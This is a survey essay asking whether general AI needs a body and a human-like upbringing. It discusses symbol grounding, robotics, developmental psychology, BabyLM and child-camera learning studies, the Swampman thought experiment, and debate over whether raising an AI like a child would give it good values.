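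## Whether it needs a body and a physical environment

The claim that AGI needs a body is harder to dismiss than the claim that it must add numbers the way humans do. Every creature that everyone agrees is intelligent has a body, and some researchers think a machine without one can only rearrange other people's words. But "a body" could mean anything from a keyboard to a pair of hands. The claim has at least four versions of increasing strength, and each includes the ones before it.

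| Demand | What it asks for | A system that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Something comes in from outside and something goes out | A translation program |
| Action with feedback | What the system does changes what it senses next, perhaps in a simulation | A program playing a video game |
| A physical body | Sensors and moving parts in the physical world, in any shape | A driverless car |
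| A human-shaped body | Roughly our limbs, senses and size | A humanoid robot |

Researchers often define embodiment by a system's relation to its environment, even when they go on to discuss robots. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), count simulated systems as embodied if they act on their surroundings and sense the results. *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (2023) is stricter. It rejects virtual characters, however human they look, because they don't live in the world that people share, and settles on robots, which can have any shape.

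Some philosophers require more than all four. *Enaction for QBists* (2024) states the enactivist view bluntly: "A robot doesn't have a body." On this view, a real body keeps remaking itself (ours replaces about 330 billion cells a day), so it has something at stake in what happens to it. A bacterium meets this condition, but a humanoid robot doesn't. This may explain well why living things care about anything, but it seems too strong as a condition on AGI, because a machine that could do all the intellectual work people do would still fail it if it had no metabolism.

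### Words and the things they stand for

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word leads only to more words. Harnad thought that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Because its symbols aren't grounded, they mean something to its users, as the words in a book do, but nothing to the program.

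In Harnad's solution, a system first keeps copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. By comparing these it can tell two horses apart, but it can't yet tell that both are horses, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. It also has to learn which features reliably separate horses from everything else. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them from examples, with feedback about the right name. New words can then be defined using grounded ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who knows this could recognize a zebra the first time they saw one.

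In Harnad's zebra example, only an elementary vocabulary needs the senses, and other words inherit their meaning from it. Even the elementary words seem to need only a camera and a teacher, since his mechanism requires recognizing things but not moving around among them. His argument therefore supports the first demand, with the extra condition that some of the input be sensory.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed this argument only at symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules for handling symbols. Searle meant the Chinese room to cover neural networks as well. A language model is a neural network, but one trained only on text still seems to connect words only to other words. Models that also train on images have less of this problem, because they connect "horse" with pictures of horses, roughly as Harnad proposed.

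In *Embodiment* (2008), Wang argues that symbols can have meaning for a text-only system. A dictionary is static, he says, but a system that uses Chinese with other people gets feedback on what it writes. In his view, a symbol's meaning for a system is the role it has played in the system's experience, and experience of language is as real as any other. On this account, a text-only system could learn to use "red" correctly in conversation, but it would need a camera to pick out a red cup.

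### Being in the world

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gives the example of reaching for a glass of water and getting milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither. It tastes like milk only once you interpret it as milk, and only then can you tell whether it is sour. Dreyfus thought that all human perception works this way, with a sense of the whole situation determining what the parts are, whereas computers of his day started from definite pieces of data and built upwards. He concluded that people have something computers lack, "an involved, self-moving, material body". He thought that even a robot, in the sense of a programmed computer with wheels and working arms, would fall short.

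Dreyfus's best example was speech, where people hear the same sound waves as different sounds depending on the meaning they expect. In 1972 nobody knew how to build a machine that could type out whatever anyone said to it, and Dreyfus thought further progress was unlikely. Phones now do this with neural networks that interpret each bit of sound using the sounds around it. He was right that context is important, but phones are a counterexample to his claim that only embodied beings can do this kind of processing.

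According to the abstract of the later book *Mind Over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus held that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours. This is the fourth demand, though he makes it only of human-like intelligence. The sociologist Harry Collins disagreed about the body. Guo's *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition* describes their long debate, in which Collins argued that social practice matters most.

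*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) revives Dreyfus's conclusion with an argument about causes. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of one water company and 37 among those of another. This was a correlation that something other than water might have explained. Snow then sealed a pump he thought was infectious, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland argues that finding causes takes interventions like this, and that computers can't have human-like intelligence because they aren't in the world and so can't intervene.

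Intervening requires meeting only the second demand. A program that changes a line of code and reruns the code to see whether the fault has gone is intervening, as Snow did. GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things. People also learn about most causes from others. Readers of Fjelland's article, for example, learn about the pump without sealing one themselves.

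His other evidence was a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. It could answer his question about whose hand it would be holding if they shook hands, but it couldn't explain why it had just called the question dumb. Current language models can easily explain such things.

Fjelland also borrows a story about a devoted psychiatrist whose patients have nightmares, fear that people are watching them, and keep getting worse. His office is in Buchenwald, and the patients are prisoners. Fjelland takes this to show that we understand people by sharing their world, not by analysing their brains. The story does show how much context matters, but readers get that context from a single sentence. He would answer that the sentence works only because readers already live in the human world. That is an argument about background knowledge, and whether text can supply enough of it is a practical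 question.

### Robots first

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, started building machines to show what he thought AI had been missing. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals in physical action, with no typed input or output. Brooks thought that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and a robot can look at it when needed. Programmers had instead been trying to give computers complete descriptions of the world.

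Rodney Brooks's first robot, Allen, was not human-shaped and had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force, stronger for nearer objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurry away. The second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third looked for distant places and headed for them. Allen's behavior looked purposeful, even though most of its parts only served to avoid collisions.

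Brooks based his main argument for starting with robots on the timeline of evolution. He dated the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago, humans to 2.5 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and react.

He seems to have been right that moving around is hard, but engineers haven't followed evolution's order. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude while robots were still learning to tidy kitchens, so advanced reasoning, at least in machines, didn't have to come after competent movement.

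*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argues that the environments need not be physical. Operating systems and databases also count as real, since they change without warning, other people use them, and mistakes in them have consequences. Experiments in them also cost much less than experiments with robots. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments.

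### The only examples anyone agrees on

Fellous and colleagues note that the only agents everyone recognizes as intelligent are humans and other animals, all of which have bodies, and that human abilities are continuous with those of chimpanzees, dolphins and octopuses. On these grounds, they hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, and that it may turn the "simulated" general intelligence of language models into actual general intelligence.

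This hypothesis is reasonable, but the agreed examples, like French's seagulls, have many other things in common. For example, they all eat, yet nobody infers that an AGI must eat. Singling out the body requires evidence that it contributes to intelligence, and several authors look for this evidence in how human minds develop. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, reviews neuroscience on the development of language and other higher abilities and concludes that AGI needs a physical body. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls it a fallacy to suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, and cites research suggesting that many or all of our abstract concepts are based on physical ones. For instance, we speak of grasping an idea or feeling down.

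*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that legal concepts such as trespass and battery presuppose someone whom others can harm or confine, but it rates embodiment as more contested than symbol grounding. A program that does legal work must account for the fact that people have bodies, but it doesn't follow that the program needs one, just as an obstetrician doesn't need to have been pregnant.

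*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023), a position essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gives several arguments that support different demands. One is that people want AGI largely for general-purpose robots. Whether this counts depends on how AGI is defined, as it did with the employment test. Another is that language leaves too much out. "Pork belly can be eaten", for example, assumes that somebody has cooked it, that it is clean, and that the eater's religion and allergies allow it. Tan and Jaiswal add that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on people having eaten similar bananas. That is true, but the machine doesn't need to have eaten them itself.

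Their most interesting argument is that, because there is no accepted test for AGI, its arrival will be a matter of judgment, and most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until an AI has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled conditions. Real-life situations are unrepeatable and require timely responses, so succeeding in them takes many abilities at once. This is a good reason to value such a test, but it supports the third demand as evidence of general intelligence, not as part of it. Their prediction about researchers' opinions has held up less well, because Chen and colleagues declared AGI achieved without any robot.

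In *Position* (2024), Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl make the more modest claim that embodied AI is the next fundamental step towards AGI. This claim has the advantage that later results can confirm or refute it.

### Laptops, pure thinkers and Helen Keller

Wang thinks much of this dispute rests on a mistake, because a laptop already has a body. Its keyboard and touchpad are sensors, its screen and speaker act on the world, and its users are part of a real environment. He argues that robots differ because the physical world doesn't adjust to their limits. Users learn to avoid questions that crash a program, but a robot has to deal with a staircase as it is. For Wang, embodiment means that a system learns from its experience and copes with uncertainty and time pressure, whatever its hardware. This replaces the demand for a body with his own definition of intelligence, and a critic could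 fairly say that he has changed the subject. But he does explain why so many people found robots a good remedy for unrealistic AI.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, goes further and argues that thought is possible without any input. He rejects the thesis that nothing can think unless it has been able to sense at some time. To make that thesis as easy as possible to defend, he counts almost anything as sensing, including awareness of one's own body. He then imagines a "pure thinker", an AI that has never had senses or even mental images and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes.

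A being that thinks without senses or a body seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is some reason to think otherwise. One possible reason is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reports that research on human mathematical thinking favours representations not tied to any particular sense. Another is that all thinking involves the body or movement, but the evidence supports this only for some thinking.

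Chalmers makes a good case that thought doesn't need senses, but his argument is less relevant to AGI. A mind that knows only arithmetic isn't general, and Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker, one without senses, would be seriously limited in what it could think about. An AGI also has to receive a problem and return an answer, so any performance-based definition already requires some kind of input and output.

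Helen Keller comes up often in this debate. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, but she went on to take a degree and write a dozen books. Turing cited her and required only that teacher and pupil be able to communicate in both directions, though he admitted that a machine without legs could not be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle. But Keller still had touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses, as Chalmers notes. In her own account, she understood what words were when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Touch gave her the kind of grounding Harnad described. Her case shows that intelligence is possible without sight and hearing, the two senses people rely on most, but it doesn't show that intelligence is possible without any senses. Chalmers knows of no one born without any working senses, and thinks that such a person would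 very likely never learn to think.

Goertzel's essay *Post-Embodied AI* reports that expert opinion on giving AI a body ranges from thoroughly unnecessary to absolutely critical. Goertzel holds that general intelligence needs no particular body, but that understanding humans may require one like ours. This narrower claim for a human-like body is more plausible. For example, a machine that had never been tired might plan a hospital rota that looked perfect but exhausted the staff. How much such a machine would miss depends on how much people can learn about experiences they have never had.

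### Kittens, blind adults and children who can't walk

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether seeing is enough for an animal to learn to use its eyes. They raised kittens in pairs, most of them in the dark until the experiment began. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other rode in a basket, which bars and chains moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

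Ten pairs took part. When the experimenters lowered the kittens towards a table, the walkers learned to stretch out their paws to meet it and the riders didn't. On a glass sheet with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep one under the other, the walkers always chose the shallow side, while the riders chose more or less at random.

This is evidence for the need for action with feedback. The riders had bodies and could move their legs inside the basket, but they lacked the link between their own movements and what they saw, which a simulation can supply. The experiment tested whether kittens could guide their movements by sight, not whether they could solve problems. The riders caught up after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

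Colour is a good test of what people can learn without sight. In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 adults blind from birth knew about the appearance of animals with what two groups of 20 and 35 sighted people knew. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially about everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so the blind participants can't simply have been remembering descriptions. They seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

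In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the causes of colour. Blind people were less likely to say that a banana is yellow. But like sighted people, they judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. So people can understand a lot about colour without seeing it, even if they miss some basic facts. These findings don't show what blind people's other senses contributed, and all the blind participants had bodies.

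Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether intelligence depends on movement. Children with the more severe forms never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease, 45 of their healthy brothers and sisters, and 59 other healthy children. The groups' average IQs were 109.6, 107.3 and 104.1 respectively, and did not differ significantly. Among the adolescents, those with the disease had higher verbal scores than the healthy ones.

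The study included milder cases, and most of the children could see, hear and use their hands a little, and other people carried them about. Some later studies of the most severe form found delays in language, but those children often have trouble breathing and spend months in hospital, and the disease may affect the brain directly. Speech isn't essential for learning language either. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described a boy who had never been able to speak but understood English. If human intelligence required normal movement, these children should have done much worse, though their cases leave open whether a mind could develop with no control over anything.

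### What models learn from text, pictures and robots

Language models let researchers study a system that has no body at all. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those given by thousands of people. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how much people experience a thing by smell or touch, or how much they use their hands or feet to interact with it.

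The models' ratings were most like people's on the non-sensory questions, less so on the sensory ones and least on those about movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual questions. (They differed from the text-only models in other ways too, but the gain was largest where one would expect vision to help.)

Text alone therefore gives a model concepts that differ from ours in predictable places. This does not show that the model is less intelligent. Blind adults also differ from sighted adults in their concepts of colour, and nobody thinks this makes them less generally intelligent. The finding supports Goertzel's point about understanding people more than it supports any requirement for AGI. The improvement also came from pictures, which meet only the first demand.

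Also in 2025, Changhe Du and colleagues tested two models that had never handled a physical object, one text-only and one that could process images. They asked the models to pick the odd one out of three objects, and collected 4.7 million such choices covering 1,854 objects. Both models' choices revealed stable categories that people could understand, such as animals and food. Statistical models of these choices also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain.

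So far, the clearest benefits have come from using text and images to improve robots, rather than from using robot data to improve abstract reasoning. If bodies were the foundation of general intelligence, one would expect robot data to improve abstract reasoning a great deal. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a robot controller called RT-2 by further training a model of web text and images on robot movements. In situations the robots hadn't met before, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier controller without the web training. The company Physical Intelligence reported something similar in 2025 with π0.5, which can tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. In its first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

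### Making coffee in a strange kitchen

In the best-known physical test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water, and work out which buttons to press. People do this with little thought, but every kitchen is different, and nobody can tell the robot in advance where the filters are. The test requires a physical body, though wheels and a gripper would be enough.

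Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a robot that could make espresso on a professional machine for more than twelve hours in a day. The robot had practised this task, whereas Wozniak's test is set in a kitchen the robot doesn't know. π0.5's work in unfamiliar homes comes closer to that test.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a much broader final goal, which it calls "physical artificial general intelligence". It defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The topics it covers under physical AGI include coping with open-ended settings, working with people and other machines, and improving without human help. The word "physical" suggests that there could be another kind of AGI. DeepMind's Levels of AGI allow for one, since they don't require physical tasks.

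As of October 2026, the monograph still describes the task ahead as getting from "narrow automation" to something more general. It singles out reliability, real-time control, long-term deployment and the move from simulation to reality. These problems are partly about intelligence and partly about hardware such as motors, batteries and fingertips. A robot that drops the mug may have planned everything correctly, and a person with paralysed arms couldn't pass Wozniak's test, although they could tell someone else exactly what to do.

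Examiners could test whether a robot fails to make coffee because of poor reasoning or poor control of its body. They could give the machine a live camera and a human helper who follows only its instructions, and have them make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the helper makes good coffee but the robot doesn't, the problem is probably the robot's control of its body. If the machine's instructions lead the helper to pour water into the toaster, better hands would not have enabled the robot to succeed.

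## Whether it needs a human-like upbringing

People can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen because they have spent years in familiar ones, where adults showed them what mugs and kettles are for. Some researchers think a machine would also need a childhood, in which it starts out knowing little and slowly becomes intelligent by living among people who teach it. This could mean that an AGI can't be built without such a childhood, or that a machine without one wouldn't count as an AGI. Experiments can provide evidence about the first claim, but the second calls for thought experiments about machines that have the necessary abilities but acquired them some other way.

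### Turing's child machine

Turing arrived at the idea of teaching a machine like a child by estimating how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He guessed that a program good enough for the imitation game would need up to a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. Sixty people working at his pace would need about fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought a child's mind might be a much shorter program. He compared it to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that it would need about as much teaching as a human child.

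Turing expected the first child machine to be a bad one. Experimenters would teach it, see how well it learned, change the program and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. The process should be faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. But the program and the teaching depend on each other. If a machine fails to learn the names of colours, either its program or its lessons might be at fault, and the only way to find out is to vary both.

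Turing thought the machine could not be taught in the same way as a child. Even if engineers gave it legs and eyes, he said, the other children at school would make too much fun of it. He also thought that rewards and punishments, which he had tried on a simple machine of his own, could be only part of the method, because a teacher who can only answer yes or no gives the pupil at most one bit of information per answer. A pupil who knew nothing about English and had to discover a 1,000-letter poem this way would need about 4.7 answers per letter on average (the base-2 logarithm of 26), or about 4,700 in total. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well.

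Developers of language models have followed part of this plan. They start with random weights instead of the blank notebook, and use rewards only in the later stages of training. But unlike a child at school, the model has no teacher while it learns to predict text, and the training text comes in no particular order.

### Babies, a preschool and a virtual child

In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Linda Smith and Michael Gasser drew six lessons for AI from research on babies. They advised that an intelligent system should use several senses at once, develop step by step, have a body, explore, live among other people and learn a language.

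In one of their examples, nine-month-old babies who see a toy through the wall of a transparent box tend to reach straight for it and hit the wall, even if the box has an opening on another side. Babies who had been playing with transparent containers at home since they were eight months old quickly found the opening, though nobody had trained them to. They had apparently learned how a transparent wall looks by seeing and touching one at the same time.

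Smith and Gasser concluded that starting as a baby is crucial to the flexible, inventive intelligence that humans have. Their evidence explains a lot about how babies develop this intelligence, but it can't rule out other ways of developing it. Some of the lessons also seem more general than others. For example, GPT-6 Astra never had an infancy, but it still had to explore to master the ARC-AGI-3 games.

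Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed an "AGI Preschool" in 2009. Young AI systems would learn and take tests in a virtual world modelled on a real preschool, with the usual activities, such as building with blocks. A preschool is simple and sheltered but still calls for many different skills, so it would soon reveal a system that was good at only one thing. Goertzel and Bugaj meant the preschool for human-like AGIs and did not claim that every AGI would need one. As with IQ tests, doing well in it would be weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a child.

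The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has built a virtual child called Tong Tong, or "Little Girl", first exhibited in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, a Tong Tong programmed to like tidiness would straighten a crooked picture frame, fetching a stool if the frame was too high. It would also find a towel and wipe up spilled milk. NextShark's *China introduces the world’s first ‘AI child’* compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Yan (2024) reported in *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* that the institute trained it with the institute's own operating system and programming language.

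The institute announced TongTong 2.0 in 2025 and put its abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old. Al Bawaba's *China unveils first AI child* reports that it can take off its shoes, negotiate, ask to put off a task and throw a tantrum. A system can behave like a child without having had a childhood. If a programmer sets Tong Tong's liking for tidiness, for example, that liking does not come from an upbringing. An AGI also would not need to throw tantrums. It is also hard to establish a mental age from a few household tasks, since a five-year-old can do thousands of other things.

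### How many words a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than large language models are trained on. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 50 million words by the age of five, or about 10 million a year, and says that children of that age process grammar much as adults do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, very roughly 11 trillion words. At 10 million words a year, a child would need roughly a million years to hear that many.

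| Source of language | Words |
|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues' recordings of one child | 225,000 |
| What a child hears in a year | 2–7 million |
| What a child hears by age five | 10–50 million |
| BabyLM competition, smaller limit | 10 million |
| BabyLM competition, larger limit | 100 million |
| Llama 3's training text | about 11 trillion |

The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches. Even so, the gap is so large that children must be doing something current models don't. Researchers have tried to find out what it is by training networks on about as much data as a child receives.

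Such an experiment can show that a certain kind of training data is enough for a given kind of network to learn an ability, but not that the data is necessary, because another machine might learn the same ability from something else, as large models learn grammar from the web. A failure doesn't show that anything else is necessary either, since a better network might succeed with the same data.

### The BabyLM competitions

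Researchers have run the BabyLM competition every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the organizers then test it, mainly on language. The best-known test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the keys on the table are old" and "the keys on the table is old", and the model has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Individual people choose the expected sentence nearly 90% of the time, and a majority vote of several people chooses it 96% of the time.

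In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of the best models, the top one scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn a great deal of grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears. But the top model's training text was not very child-like. Only about 10% of it was talk aimed at children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of texts generated by another language model.

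Models do much worse on constructions that linguists have used to argue that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. To turn "the girl who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner using the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would ask "Is the girl who smiling can swim?" Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to prefer the correct rule. In another set of tests, models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute nor prove the case for innate grammar.

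Making the training more like a childhood has helped little. Arranging the text from simple to complex gave no consistent improvement. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on the sentence pairs as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. The organizers of the 2025 competition added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher. In the winning entry, the student model continued a story and a larger model scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Scores were generally higher without a teacher, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

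The BabyLM organizers dropped the separate tracks for teachers and pictures in 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that too few people had entered, no model with a teacher had beaten the best text-only models, and no entry using pictures had beaten the organizers' own examples. This isn't strong evidence against pictures, since only one model competed in that track in 2025, and the organizers accept that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

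The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French model entered in the competition, reports that the best grammar score then on that track's leaderboard was 80.75%, for English. The French model scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French, but the two tests use different sentences, so the scores don't show which model is better.

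Models of this size can't reliably pick up a new task from instructions or examples in their input, which is a more serious weakness for general intelligence. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A five-year-old who has heard perhaps a hundredth as much language can learn a card game by being told the rules. Nobody yet knows how to give a network this ability with so little language.

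The results also depend heavily on the network. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model trained on so little text mostly reflects the bias of its architecture, training method and starting weights. If so, a good score may be due as much to the designers' choices as to what children's experience contains.

### Learning through a child's eyes

Vong and colleagues used video from a camera that one child wore on their head now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video cover about 1% of the child's waking hours. The researchers matched 37,500 transcribed remarks with the frames recorded at the same moments, without labeling what any word referred to. They then trained a network to represent a remark and a frame similarly if the two had occurred together, and differently if they hadn't.

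The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's own recordings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time over 22 words, where guessing would give 25%. When they shuffled the remarks and frames before training, the score fell to 26.7%. A similar network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web scored only 66.7%. But on pictures of single objects against a white background, the child's network fell to 34.7%, while the web-trained one scored 99.4%.

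Vong and colleagues showed that a neural network can link some words to things by simple association, without innate rules about what words are likely to mean. The network also made some odd mistakes. For example, it connected "hand" with sand, because adults mostly talked about the child's hands when the child was playing in it. The network took no actions itself, but the child helped it learn by turning to look at things and picking them up.

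More video hasn't solved the problem. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of video from children's head cameras, and both scored near chance on a broad test of nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. The same methods worked well with a comparable amount of captioned photographs. Parents seldom describe what their child is looking at, so the words in the video rarely match the pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, Lin and colleagues scored the match at 0.012 for the children's video and 0.916 for the captioned photographs. Children learn from poorly matched data, so it must be good enough for some learner, presumably one that also uses gestures, its own actions and its guesses about what people mean.

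Networks have done much better with the physical side of a child's experience. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a video frame from a random 10% of that frame and a frame from less than half a second earlier. To do this well, the network has to learn how things move. The researchers then used simple procedures to get answers from it. For example, they find the edges of a cup by shifting a small patch of it in the input and checking what else the network predicts will move with the patch.

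After training on 868 hours of video from children's lives, the network correctly judged which of two points was farther away over 90% of the time, and was nearly perfect on most short tests of what happens when a hand moves objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, less than two weeks of waking life, did about as well on most tasks. This was true even when it was trained on the video only once, in roughly the order the child had lived it.

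This is good evidence that a learner can acquire some of what Chollet calls Core Knowledge from experience. But the researchers wrote the procedures that extract answers from the network, and the one for finding a cup relies on the idea that the parts of an object move together. A defender of innate knowledge could say that this idea is already much of what a baby needs. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution might have supplied something like these procedures, and experience the rest. If so, a child's brain would start with a little more built in than Turing hoped. The network also has no vocabulary, and the researchers didn't test it for object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

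### Swampman and the copied model

Suppose engineers never find out how to raise a machine but build one in some other way that is as able as a raised machine would be. Someone could still insist that it isn't an AGI because it had no upbringing.

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case of adult abilities without a past. Lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson nevertheless thought that Swampman couldn't recognize these friends, because it had never met them. He also doubted that Swampman meant anything by its words or had any thoughts at all.

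Swampman would lack general intelligence if it required a developmental history. Yet he could do Davidson's job, and he would learn a new card game as fast as Davidson would have. Definitions based on current performance or future learning would include him. It seems very odd to say that he lacks general intelligence when the lack would make no difference to anything he could do.

The problem is a practical one for language models, because a company that has trained a model can copy its file of weights to thousands of other computers. Each copy has all the original's abilities but has not been trained itself. If an AGI needed an upbringing of its own, the original might be an AGI while the copy that answers users' questions was not. Gubrud counted such copying as an advantage, and it would be strange if a machine did not count as intelligent because it was a copy.

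Someone who thinks history matters can reply that the copies inherit the original's past. Training produced their weights, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by accident. This distinction is reasonable, and it would exclude only a model whose weights arose by chance, for example from a random number generator that happened to produce them. But it means that a system doesn't need an upbringing of its own. It also doesn't show that the upbringing must be human-like, since a model that learned from a trillion web pages has a past too.

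The best argument that history matters concerns what thoughts are about. Suppose Davidson had a friend, Anna, whose identical twin he had never met. When he thought "Anna is tall", he was thinking about Anna and not her twin, because he had met Anna. Swampman has the same brain state but has met neither of them, so nothing seems to make his thought about one twin rather than the other. Davidson compared this to sunburn, because skin in exactly the same condition is sunburnt only if the sun burned it.

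What a thought refers to plausibly depends partly on the past, but that doesn't mean general intelligence requires a history. Swampman reasons as well as Davidson, and he could prove a theorem or mend a boiler on his first day. If his words lack a connection to Anna, he can gain one by meeting her. The history that reference needs also isn't much like a childhood, since people can talk about Anna if a friend has merely mentioned her. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words might refer in a similar way, because they come from people who used them to refer to things. On that view, a model's "Paris" can be about Paris because the people who wrote its training text were talking about Paris.

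### Raising a machine to be good

Another reason some people want to raise AI like a child is to give it good values. According to an article in Quartz, "creating a safe AI is not that different than raising a decent human". General intelligence doesn't require good values, since clever criminals have it too. But if a human-like upbringing would give an AGI good values, that would be a strong reason to provide one, even if the AGI could become intelligent without it. According to the same article, however, parenting helps shape tyrants as well as geniuses, and failing with an AI could do far more damage.

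Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2008 that upbringing works on children only because of what is already inside them. He compared it to the way some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. This takes more inborn machinery than growing the fur all the time, because the animal also needs a way to sense the cold and a link from that to its skin. A lizard lacks this machinery, so it doesn't grow fur in a cold room. In Yudkowsky's view, a child who becomes kind because its parents are kind is also showing an inborn response to its environment. Evolution built that response over millions of years, and he saw no reason to expect it in a machine with a different design. Alexander and Yudkowsky returned to the example in a later dialogue, and *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same case against treating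 brains or AIs as blank slates.

The teacher of Turing's child machine decides what counts as a reward, but a child's brain determines what the child finds rewarding, as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* points out. Parents influence only the input the brain receives. A smile, for example, encourages a toddler because toddlers' brains are built to like smiles.

Yudkowsky went on to argue that anyone who knew how to make a machine become kind in response to kind parents could more easily make it kind whatever happened. This step is less convincing, because responding to circumstances isn't always more complicated than ignoring them. A program that can learn any language from examples may be much shorter than one with French built in. A general learner might pick up values in the same way, without a special mechanism for each. But a machine could learn what people value without caring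 about it, as a con artist does.

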